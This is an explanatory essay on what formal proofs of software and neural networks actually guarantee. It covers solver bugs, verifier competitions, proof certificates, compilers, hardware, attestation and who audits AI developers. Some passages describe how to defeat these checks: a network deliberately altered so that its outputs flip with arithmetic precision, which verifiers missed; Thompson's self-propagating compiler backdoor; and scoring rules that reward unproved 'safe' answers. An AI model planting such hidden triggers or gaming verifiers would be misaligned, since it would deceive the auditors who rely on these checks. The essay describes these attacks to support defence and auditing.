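Later campaigns found a smaller share of serious bugs. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) ran about ten million formulas through Z3 and cvc5 and reported 45 bugs, including 35 crashes and four soundness bugs. Three of the Z3 bugs had been present for more than six years. Park, Winterer and colleagues attribute the decline in critical bugs to the solvers' growing maturity, though they also found a soundness bug that had been in CVC4's handling of text for almost four years.

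It is less clear how often solver bugs lead to false claims about programs. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) describes tests of Boogie, the layer between Dafny and Z3, in which Boogie never accepted an incorrect program. The tests could easily have missed such a case, because it usually takes unusual constraints to trigger a solver's soundness bug, and random programs seldom produce them. Donaldson, who has helped find bugs in Dafny, is "not fully sold" on the danger. His doubt seems reasonable for honest developers, who would hit a bug only by accident. It is much less reassuring when a supplier deliberately looks for one, as Kumar's false disproof of Collatz showed for kernels.

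New solvers may also appear faster than testers can examine them. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes a solver, written entirely by AI, that solved more problems than the winner of the linear real arithmetic category in a 2026 competition. It calls correctness a natural concern when an agent combines many algorithms.

### How a network verifier bounds an output

A neural network verifier usually has to show that an output stays within limits for every input in some region. A typical region contains all the images that differ from a given photograph by a small amount per pixel. Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

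```
h₁ = max(0, x − 1)
h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)
y  = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂
```

Let y be the margin by which the network prefers the correct label, so the network is right whenever y is positive. The original input is x = 1, and the verifier has to cover every x from 0 to 2.

The method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5. This range includes negative values, so it neither proves nor disproves the property. But y could equal −0.5 only if both neurons equalled 1 at once, which is impossible for any x. The verifier can tighten the range by splitting the region at x = 1. On the left half, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. The right half gives the same bound with the neurons' roles reversed, so the property holds.

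Researchers call this *branch and bound*. With many neurons, the number of cases can double at every split, so the leading tools use linear functions of the input as bounds instead of fixed ranges, which are looser and require more splits. Three tools can now settle all 186 standard questions about ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

### Exact proofs about networks that round

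The calculation above used exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1. The order of the terms also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in both formats. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change between machines or even between runs.

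A rounding error of a millionth would not matter with a margin of 0.5, but it matters when the margin is tiny or when the network's supplier designed it to exploit rounding. Szász and colleagues altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision of the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

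Every verifier tested missed the change triggered by precision and the hardest of the three changes triggered by the order of additions. All of them caught the easiest of the three. The hardest never activated in the eight environments tested, so it shows a gap in the guarantee more than a working attack.

Szász and colleagues summarise two narrower attacks from 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the verifier's own optimisation software, and Jia and Rinard relied on the verifier and the deployed network using different precision. The newer attack does not need a mistake in the verifier. The tools correctly bound the real-valued function, but the deployed network rounds its calculations and so computes a different function. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not change this.

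A bound can hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the network, and if these never vary. An auditor would need those details from whoever runs the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for guarantees based on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

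Another option is to verify the code that carries out the network's arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers, no wrong ones, and no verdict on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also 121 false alarms. Only PeSCo wrongly declared programs safe, in 10 to 27 cases depending on how it modelled mathematical functions.

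### A competition with penalties

Researchers test neural network verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on this year's 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it.

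In earlier years the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance in these counterexamples, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Now the input must meet the specification exactly, and a fixed version of standard software computes the output. If the output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001, the organisers still award the tool its points but do not penalise other tools that answered "safe". Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in borderline cases depends on the software that runs the network.

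Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. These are some of the results from the main track:

| Tool | Place | Solved, of 3,373 | Wrong or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

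The last column counts both false claims and correct answers submitted with faulty counterexamples. Agate's developer reports that a late bug spoiled its counterexamples, which means many of its answers were probably right. Most of the penalties for NeuralSAT and nnenum came from one set of 1,080 questions about small text classifiers, including one meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 1,080 without a penalty. Vibecheck is AI-written; its developers built it in two months with Claude Code.

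The scoring still rewards some guesses. If q is the chance of a penalty, answering "safe" without a proof gains points on average when

10(1 − q) − 150q > 0

that is, when q is below one in sixteen. A wrong "safe" costs nothing unless some tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples a network's outputs and answers "safe" if it finds no violation, a method that its developer openly describes as unsound. It got full marks on two sets of problems.

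The results of a tool called ACT are harder to judge. On a set of 200 questions about vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, ACT answered "safe" to all 200, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT took first place on that set because nobody found a counterexample, but the rules give no way to tell whether its other 77 answers are right. ACT may have a better method for these networks. However, on another set of image classifiers it proved only 35 properties to α,β-CROWN's 127, and it incurred ten penalties elsewhere.

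Benchmarks with known answers can expose bugs in verifiers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes 26 networks trained to contain 206 hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches miss. These networks exposed bugs in the verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem that the competition took from this benchmark had a counterexample, so any answer of "safe" probably meant a bug. A developer who knew this could have hidden such bugs by suppressing that answer. The 2026 version seems to have fixed the weakness, since five tools agreed that 14 of its 60 problems were safe. The α,β-CROWN team supplied the benchmark, and their own tool received its only penalty there.

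Another set encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, half with a solution and half without. Four tools solved all 100, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, received 14 penalties. The organisers only plan to explore using known answers as the official truth. Requiring proofs for "safe" answers is a longer-term goal.

### Certificates

A certificate supplies the evidence that a bare "unsat" or "safe" lacks. For the two-neuron network, it would record the split at x = 1 and a short calculation for each half. On the left half, y = 0.5 + x. If the property failed there, then 0.5 + x ≤ 0, and adding the known fact −x ≤ 0 would give 0.5 ≤ 0, which is impossible. On the right half, y = 2.5 − x, and adding x − 2 ≤ 0 to 2.5 − x ≤ 0 gives the same contradiction.

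*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that a Marabou certificate is a tree of splits in which each branch ends in a list of multipliers for combining linear inequalities into a contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the inequalities are contradictory. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the splits cover every case, so it can be far simpler than the verifier, whose code is usually too complex to prove correct. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) notes that researchers normally argue for a new method's soundness with pen and paper, which leaves the code unproved.

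Certificates can be large because every split adds branches. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that shrinks them by 37 to 82 per cent on average and cuts checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, while adding 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time. These figures compare shorter certificates with longer ones, so they exclude most of the computation needed to produce a certificate at all.

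Few network verifiers produce certificates. *PICID* (2025) reports that "only a handful" do, and identifies one formally verified checker, which handles only small networks. None of the developers' descriptions of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 mentions certificates, although NeuralSAT's developers have published research on them. Marabou did not compete. Its standard checker is part of Marabou itself, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so an outsider would want a separate one.

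Some techniques that make verifiers fast are hard to certify. One replaces the network with a simpler one whose outputs include all those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part certificate, with one part showing that the simpler network is safe and the other that its outputs do include all the original's.

Certificates are more established for logic solvers, but they take work to add. *LLM2SMT* (2026), which describes another AI-written solver, reports that the hardest part was producing proofs that Lean would accept, and that this still fails on some problems.

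### What an auditor can check

A certificate removes the need to trust the solver, but the result still depends on the formula. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes how Sundance, a new solver, silently ignored commands to withdraw an assumption. Suppose a script assumes x > 5, temporarily adds x < 3, withdraws it and then checks whether any x satisfies the remaining assumption. The answer should be "sat", but a solver that kept both assumptions would answer "unsat" and could prove it. In the reported case, a formally verified checker accepted Sundance's proof because it was a valid proof about a different problem. An auditor should therefore generate the formula independently from the program and specification, and check the certificate against it. For a neural network, the auditor also has to confirm that the certificate refers to the network in use, and a certificate over real numbers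 does not cover rounding.

Without a certificate, an auditor can rerun the tool, try a different one, or search for a counterexample on the hardware that will run the system. One counterexample refutes the claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. Rerunning the tool can also be inconclusive. Donaldson reports that renaming a variable can make an SMT-based proof fail, and that production teams at AWS have seen verified code stop verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. An auditor who gets a timeout would not know whether the original claim was false or the solver just searched differently, so the supplier should provide the exact versions and settings along with the code.

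## From the proved model to the running machine

The payment gate could have a good formula, a valid proof and a certificate that anyone can recheck, and still pay out £5,000 without approval, because the proof is about a mathematical function and the bank takes its instructions from a computer. The payment also depends on the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and the *runtime library*, which is the supporting code that allocates memory and reads files. A fault in any of these can release a payment that the function would have held.

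### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that nobody can close the gap between a proved model and a running machine. He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program depends on physical causes. People learn about those by observation, which never gives certainty. He concluded that verification is "not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance.

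The dispute that followed was partly about what the field had promised. C. A. R. Hoare, one of its founders, had written that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" could in principle be deduced from its text. In 1989, the logician Jon Barwise repeated Hoare's sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* without the quoted phrase, and a mathematician wrote in to complain. With that phrase, Hoare's claim is conditional on the environment, like the formula E, M ⊨ φ. Fetzer's point is then that no deduction can establish that the real environment matches E.

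Several computer scientists accepted this but denied that it mattered much. Bevier, Smith and Young replied that verification is a physical science whose aim is accurate prediction. They thought the difference between a physical logic gate and its Boolean function was small enough to ignore. Dobson and Randell treated a proof as evidence that a program will run correctly, and accused Fetzer of mistaking it for an explanation. Barwise called verification a branch of applied mathematics, in no worse a position than other branches. He thought models of computers were better than most models in science, but models of a system's users and surroundings were much worse.

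Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, answers that Fetzer's argument works only against people who think verification makes testing unnecessary. Some people did think so. McCarthy's draft reply to Fetzer, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), gives the goal of the field as "to eliminate testing the program on cases". Yet the same draft lists what can still go wrong with a verified program: the machine, the manual that describes it, the compiler, the proof checker and the specification. McCarthy's example is a program that directs aircraft to land. Whether the program issues the right instructions is a mathematical question, but a safe landing also depends on sensors, radios and pilots.

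Fetzer was right that a proof cannot guarantee what a machine does, but his further claim that there is little to gain from one doesn't follow. A proof's value depends on how often its assumptions fail and whether anyone can test them, and there is now a good deal of evidence on both.

### From the code to the model

Engineers who prove something about a model need a reason to think that the code does only what the model allows. If B(X) is the set of all behaviours of X, they need

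B(code) ⊆ B(model)

The model must include everything that happens in reality. A safety property that holds for every behaviour of the model then holds for every behaviour of the code. The model may also include things that never happen, but these can cause false alarms.

AI models often leave things out when they model real systems. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests them on modelling eleven such systems in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and steps. The systems range from a simple lock of about 200 lines to the 5,360-line leader election code in ZooKeeper, a coordination service for groups of servers. To measure how well the AI's model matches the real system, the researchers add logging to the system and run it. In the current version of the test, they split the log into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after, and a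 tool checks whether the AI's model permits each step.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* (2026) reports that leading AI models scored close to 100 per cent on syntax but averaged about 46 per cent on conformity to the code. When a ZooKeeper server changes its vote, the new vote overwrites the old one. Claude Sonnet's TLA+ model kept both, so a server that switched candidates could count for each. The same TLA+ model rejected any message from a later round of voting. A real server advances its own round number and then handles the message, which happens in every election. A proof about this TLA+ model would not cover what a real server does after receiving such a message.

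The 46 per cent applies to language models working without special tools. SIGOPS also reports that Specula, an agent the team is building for this work, gets a perfect score for conformity. That score covers only what happened while the log was running. In one test, the logged run never used a particular lock operation, so the tool had no steps of that operation to check.

Amazon routinely compares the running code for its policy language Cedar with a formal model. Its engineers maintain fast production code in Rust and a shorter, executable model in Lean. They prove properties of the model, then generate many random policies and requests and run both versions on them. If one version allows a request and the other denies it, at least one is wrong. Craig Disselkoen and colleagues reported in *How We Built Cedar* (2024) that the proofs had exposed four bugs and random testing another 21. Amazon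 publishes both versions, so an outsider can repeat the comparison.

Random tests can statistically bound how often the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on a share q of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all miss the disagreement is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives q ≈ 3/n. If the 70,000 random sequences behind the governance layer described earlier were independent, they give 95 per cent confidence that the versions disagree on fewer than about one sequence in 23,000. This bound does not cover attacks, because an attacker would not choose sequences at random.

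A translator that turns source code into a model by fixed rules is easier to audit than a person or an AI model doing the same job. Anyone can run it on the published code and check whether it produces the same model. Tolmach and Klaus add that fixing a faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it, whereas correcting an AI's translation fixes only that one. The rules may still be wrong, as they were in VerCors and Nagini.

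### Where verified systems have failed

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for faults in three verified research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several servers that have to keep their data consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs.

| Where the fault was | Bugs | Example |
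|---|---|---|
| The *shim*, unproved code that connects the proved part to networks, disks and clients | 11 | A line break inside one client request made the server carry out a second command |
| Specification | 2 | Engineers could disable the protection against duplicate requests, and the proof still succeeded |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

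The last example combined two mistakes. IronFleet's package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The build tool read a line of output that listed no errors and stopped reading before the line that reported the crash. It then built the program as if the proof had succeeded, and would have done the same for a program that asserted something false. An outsider can catch this in minutes by giving the tools a false claim and checking that they reject it.

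None of the bugs was a mistake in the protocols by which the servers reach agreement, which are notoriously hard to get right. However, one crash occurred in code generated from the verified part. The proof had in effect assumed unlimited memory, but a function that listed missing requests ran out of stack memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. All four had protocol bugs, but these made up only 12 of the 555 reports, while management tools and storage accounted for 390. The researchers warn against comparing the totals because the systems differ so much in size and use. Still, a proof of the protocol alone would have addressed about 2 per cent of the reported bugs.

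They propose testing the shim by itself. They wrote a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts writes to disk and makes the operating system return errors. This tool and tests of the specifications and verifiers together detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The faults clustered in a few hundred lines of code, few enough for an outside auditor to read.

#### The test of lean-zip

A more recent case shows how far down the faults can go. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the library by Claude in April 2026. Claude was given the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Over about 19 hours,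 16 testing programs ran the library more than 105 million times.

Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find a serious one in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, the extra 24 being for its own records. A 64-bit computer does this sum modulo 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

The runtime therefore sets aside 23 bytes and then lets the program read a file of any length into them. A 156-byte ZIP file that misstates the size of its contents is enough to trigger this. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

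The other bug was in the ZIP header parser, which nobody had proved anything about. The parser accepts whatever size the header states. A false size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and stop, and one close to 2⁶⁴ causes the overflow in the runtime. Checking the stated size in the parser would have blocked this attack on both bugs.

The clean result for the proved code is weaker evidence for the value of proof than it looks. The tests were mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean, like many modern languages, prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems. Claude itself credited Lean's type system in its assessment. The round-trip theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker would send a file made some other way.

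### Compilers

The compiler stands between the proved source code and the processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested eleven compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

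CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, also had bugs. In one case it had to compile the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x), which is true because the right-hand side is 0 or 1. CompCert's code gave false because it compared the values as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into a very large number. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which first reads the C program and which the proof did not cover at the time. Another fault was in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of one number in an instruction. In that case, the next tool in the chain rejected the result.

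CompCert's main developer extended the proof to part of the front end. About six years of processor time spent testing with Csmith then revealed no more wrong-code errors, and CompCert had none of the optimisation bugs that Yang and colleagues had found in every other compiler they tested. This is the best evidence in this section that proof works, because the tests targeted the kind of error that the proof rules out.

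seL4's developers took a different approach and checked the compiler's output. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the work, describes how:

1. An ordinary compiler such as GCC turns the kernel's C code into a binary.
2. A tool takes the C code, with the same formal meaning as in the main proof, and the binary, with its meaning given by a formal model of the ARM or RISC-V processor.
3. The tool proves automatically that the binary is a correct translation of the C code.

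Since the C code meets the specification and the binary matches the C code, the binary meets the specification. If GCC makes a mistake, the check that the binary matches the C code should fail. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein applied this method to all the functions in the earlier proof, about 9,500 lines of C, but not to the assembly routines or the direct accesses to hardware controls. The automatic step works at moderate levels of optimisation and relies on SMT solvers, which must also be trusted. OSS-Verify also avoids trusting the compiler, because its theorems are about compiled code.

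A buyer of seL4 must also check which version of the kernel the proof covers. According to *Which code is verified?*, a post in the project's forum, every C function in a verified configuration has a proof, is covered by an explicit assumption instead, or never runs. A different processor or build option brings in other files, which the proof may not cover.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

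Compiler bugs are accidents. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a deliberate attack that leaves nothing in any source code:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker makes a further change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it puts both changes into the new compiler.
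3. The attacker builds this compiler, installs it and restores the original source code.

An attacker can corrupt a compiler so that using it to rebuild the compiler from clean source produces another corrupted compiler. The corrupted compiler could also add code to the payment gate to pay a particular account on demand, and the proof about the gate's source code would remain valid. A verified compiler does not prevent this by itself, because somebody has to build it with another compiler.

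In 2005, David Wheeler published a countermeasure called *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, s is its source code, and T is an unrelated compiler. The auditor compiles s with T to get B₁, which should behave as s prescribes, although its instructions differ from A's because T generates different code. The auditor then compiles s with B₁ to get B₂. If A has not been tampered with and was itself built from s, then A and B₂ are both what the compiler described by s produces when it compiles s, so they should be identical, provided that compilation is deterministic. If A contains Thompson's trick and T does not, A and B₂ differ.

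Wheeler applied the method to GCC and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, where it detected the corruption. T may have bugs or even a back door, so long as it doesn't corrupt s in the same way as A. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result, which suggests that accidental errors will rarely spoil the comparison. Their result offers little evidence about an attacker who corrupts both compilers, but keeping the choice of T private makes such an attack harder, as it does with kernels. A match establishes only that A corresponds to s, so A would still contain any back door written openly in s.

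### Hardware

At the hardware level, proofs assume that the processor works as documented. The seL4 proofs assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it runs within its operating limits. They also assume that managing caches, which hold copies of recently used data, does not affect what the kernel does.

Real processors have broken subtler assumptions. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks published in 2018, exploit the fact that processors start executing instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. The results are still correct, but the timing of later operations can reveal secrets. HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library, assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, which is not true on some processors. A proof that the code computes the right answer still holds in these cases, but it doesn't protect against leaks through timing.

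In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) prove in Rocq that the cycle-by-cycle timing of one processor design depends only on events that its specification lists, such as which memory addresses a program uses. They combine this with a proof that an encryption program keeps its secrets out of those events. This gives a single theorem about the program on that processor, so nobody has to trust the description of the instruction set that connects the two. The design has a minimal instruction set and runs one thread at a time, and the theorem does not cover power consumption or attacks by someone with physical access. The theorem also applies only to the design, so checking that a factory built a chip to that design requires inspection, and an outsider can inspect very few chips.

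### Saying what remains

With so many assumptions, a buyer depends on the supplier to write them down. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* does this well. The project covers 16,700 lines of Rust, including parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, with 237,000 lines of Lean. Its report lists what a reader has to trust:

- the Rust compiler, including the parts that generate instructions for each processor;
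- Charon and Aeneas, the two programs that translate Rust into Lean;
- Lean's kernel and two proof commands that use compiled code;
- assumptions about Rust's standard library and about special processor instructions, which the team copied from the manufacturers' manuals;
- the programs that call the library, which have to respect its preconditions;
- the formal version of each cryptographic standard.

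The report also states that the proofs do not cover timing leaks. SymCrypt's developers test the compiled binaries for these leaks, which gives weaker assurance.

An auditor can start with a list like this. One of the two proof commands, native_decide, runs a compiled program and accepts its answer without a kernel check of the steps. It therefore adds Lean's compiler and runtime to the trusted base, and Claude found the overflow in the runtime. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, so an auditor can see which results depend on native_decide and ask for the others to be presented separately.

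### Is this the program that was audited?

An auditor who has approved the gate's source code and its proof still needs to know that the binary file the company installs came from that source code.

*Reproducible builds* let anyone check that a program was built from its published source code. Two builds of the same source code usually differ, because build tools record the time, a folder name or the order in which they read the files. Developers can remove these differences and publish the exact tools they used. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare its *hash*, a short fingerprint that in practice no other file shares, with the original's. If several people who don't know each other get the same hash, an attacker could have tampered with the build only by corrupting all their computers or a tool they all used.

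The rebuild has to start from the source code that the proof covers. In 2024 an attacker hid a back door in xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems. The attack used a build script that was in the release package but not in the public source repository, so a rebuild from the package would have reproduced the back door.

A matching file on the company's website may still not be the one in service. Dickson saw no way for a user to check this for a service reached over a network. *Attestation* is a partial answer. Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026), in *Cerisier*, describe how a protected program, an *enclave*, gets a certificate from the hardware. For the payment gate the steps would be:

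1. The auditor publishes the hash of the approved binary.
2. When the gate starts, the processor isolates its memory, computes its hash and gives it a pair of keys for signing messages.
3. The processor signs a certificate that ties the public key to the hash, using a secret key built into the chip.
4. The bank checks the certificate against the auditor's hash, and from then on accepts only payments that carry the gate's signature.

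The last step also helps enforce mediation, the requirement that no payment bypass the gate, because the bank now refuses payments that arrive by another route. It does not prevent false approvals.

The bank no longer has to trust the company's operating system, but it does have to trust the chip, its firmware and the manufacturer's keys. Rousseau and colleagues proved in Rocq that a client which checks such certificates can rely on the enclave's results, even when hostile code controls everything between them. Their proof is about an idealised processor, so Fetzer's gap between model and machine recurs at the level of the chip. In October 2025 researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors by tapping the connection to the memory with equipment that cost under $1,000, in an attack called TEE.fail. Someone with such a key can issue certificates for a gate that isn't running.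 Attestation therefore gives the bank more assurance against a remote intruder than against the company, which has the machine in its own building.

### Updates

A proof covers one version of a program, and most programs change every few weeks. Wilcox, Anton and colleagues call re-verification "inevitable" in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (2016). Developers can rerun the old proof on the new code, but if it fails, they have to repair the proof or find the bug in the code. This upkeep was long a reason not to verify ordinary software, but AI is making it less work. The Aeneas team originally needed about six months to verify one layer of an encryption algorithm. By September 2026, an AI agent needed about a week to specify, write and verify a whole additional algorithm, with a few days of human review. The tools also improved over that period,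 so the speedup is not all due to AI.

Sometimes the developers can prove that the old result still applies. For a new version gate′ of the payment gate it is enough to show that

∀S ∀p: gate′(S, p) = pay → gate(S, p) = pay

The old theorem still covers the new gate's large payments if the old gate would have made them too, because it proves that any large payment the old gate makes is on the approved list. A new daily cap meets this condition because it only stops payments. A fast route for urgent invoices does not, because the new gate would pay an urgent £5,000 that the old one would have held.

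Other updates, such as a new compiler, a repaired runtime or new processor firmware, change the environment model but not the source code. The source proof still holds, but the developers have to rebuild the binary, repeat any check like seL4's and give the auditor a new hash. The bank then has to stop accepting the old hash. Otherwise an attacker could start the faulty earlier version, which would still get a genuine certificate.

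Changes around the proved code are the easiest to miss. Suppose engineers speed up the service by giving the gate a copy of the approved list that refreshes every ten minutes. They haven't changed the gate, so its proof still passes. But if an approver withdraws consent at 10:01, the money may still leave at 10:05, because the S in the theorem is now the copy. If the hash covers the whole service, the auditor can at least see from it that something has changed, but will find no difference by comparing only the proved files.

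## Who audits AI developers now, and what the law requires

Checking a formula, a proof and an installed binary takes an auditor with the access and the skill to do it. Several organisations test AI developers' models, and new laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans, but nobody has a clear legal duty to audit a formal specification or the tool used to check a proof.

### The auditors

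Governments run some of the best-known testing institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds work in this field, says that both institutes and the European Commission's AI Office need outside expertise just to fulfil their basic mandates.

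The private evaluators are smaller. METR, with 21 to 50 staff, measures how long a task an AI model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, with 15 to 20, looks for deception in models, and FAR.AI attacks the safeguards around them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI safety. Most evaluators see only what an ordinary user sees, but a few get more access. METR, for instance, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that two of its Claude models would commit sabotage.

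| Auditor | Access | Funding | Specifications, proofs and verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, CAISI | Voluntary; mostly the model's behaviour, sometimes some internals | Government | Mainly tests behaviour |
| METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI | Voluntary, usually under confidential contracts | Across the sector, philanthropy and AI companies | Mainly test behaviour |
| A developer's internal auditors | Potentially everything | The developer | Could examine all three, but are not independent |
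| AVERI | Whatever a developer agrees to for a pilot audit | Donations, some from AI companies' employees | Proposes formal verification for audit tools |

The evaluators could already recheck a published proof. They mainly lack staff who can read the theorem, because testing a chatbot for deception does little to prepare someone to judge whether a Lean formula matches a payment rule.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) advocates much deeper audits. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). It had raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI is closer to a think tank than an auditing firm. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage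 writes that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", although it plans some pilot audits.

Its main proposal is a scale of four assurance levels. The costs are loose estimates:

| Level | Time and access | Cost | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; the model's interface and some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Anything the company conceals |
| 2 | Months; some model internals, interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
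| 3 | Several years; full access | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware |
| 4 | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Only level 4 uses formal verification, and only for the software that keeps tamper-evident records of what the company's computers did. The proof would protect the audit's evidence but would not show that the AI is safe. At level 4, testers also attack the verification mechanisms, which is the closest the scheme comes to auditing a verifier. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 4 infeasible but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

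They also warn of *abstraction errors*, where an auditor assesses one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. This mistake is easy to make with formal proof because a proof gives such a definite answer about one part. An auditor could correctly approve the payment gate while a version of the agent customised for one large customer holds its own bank credentials.

### Public or private auditors?

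In 2024, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* to work out who should examine advanced AI. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

They rated each regime from 1 to 3 on seven factors, using rough proxies such as the number of Google News results for public concern and auditors' salaries for the rarity of their skills. They then compared the ratings with how much of the auditing a public body did. Public bodies did more where risks were severe or poorly understood, where checking was expensive, where the information was sensitive, and where a few firms dominated the market. Private auditors did more where there were many products to check and the tests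 were standard.

They derive a procedure from this pattern. A policymaker first asks whether the audit is critical to public safety. If it is, a public body should conduct the audit or appoint the auditor. The policymaker then asks who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Developers should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standard. For AI, this procedure puts governments in charge of tests for critical risks that need sensitive information or access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could audit management practices and most security, and run standard benchmarks.

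Stein and colleagues' argument is weak where it infers what regimes should do from what they do. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works well. They assume instead that a regime tends to be effective when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry.

They do not discuss formal proofs, but their procedure still gives a sensible division of labour for them. Rechecking a proof certificate is standard and takes little effort, so a private firm or the customer could do it. Judging the specification for a power grid takes far more effort and has no standard method, so by their criteria a public body or its appointee should do it.

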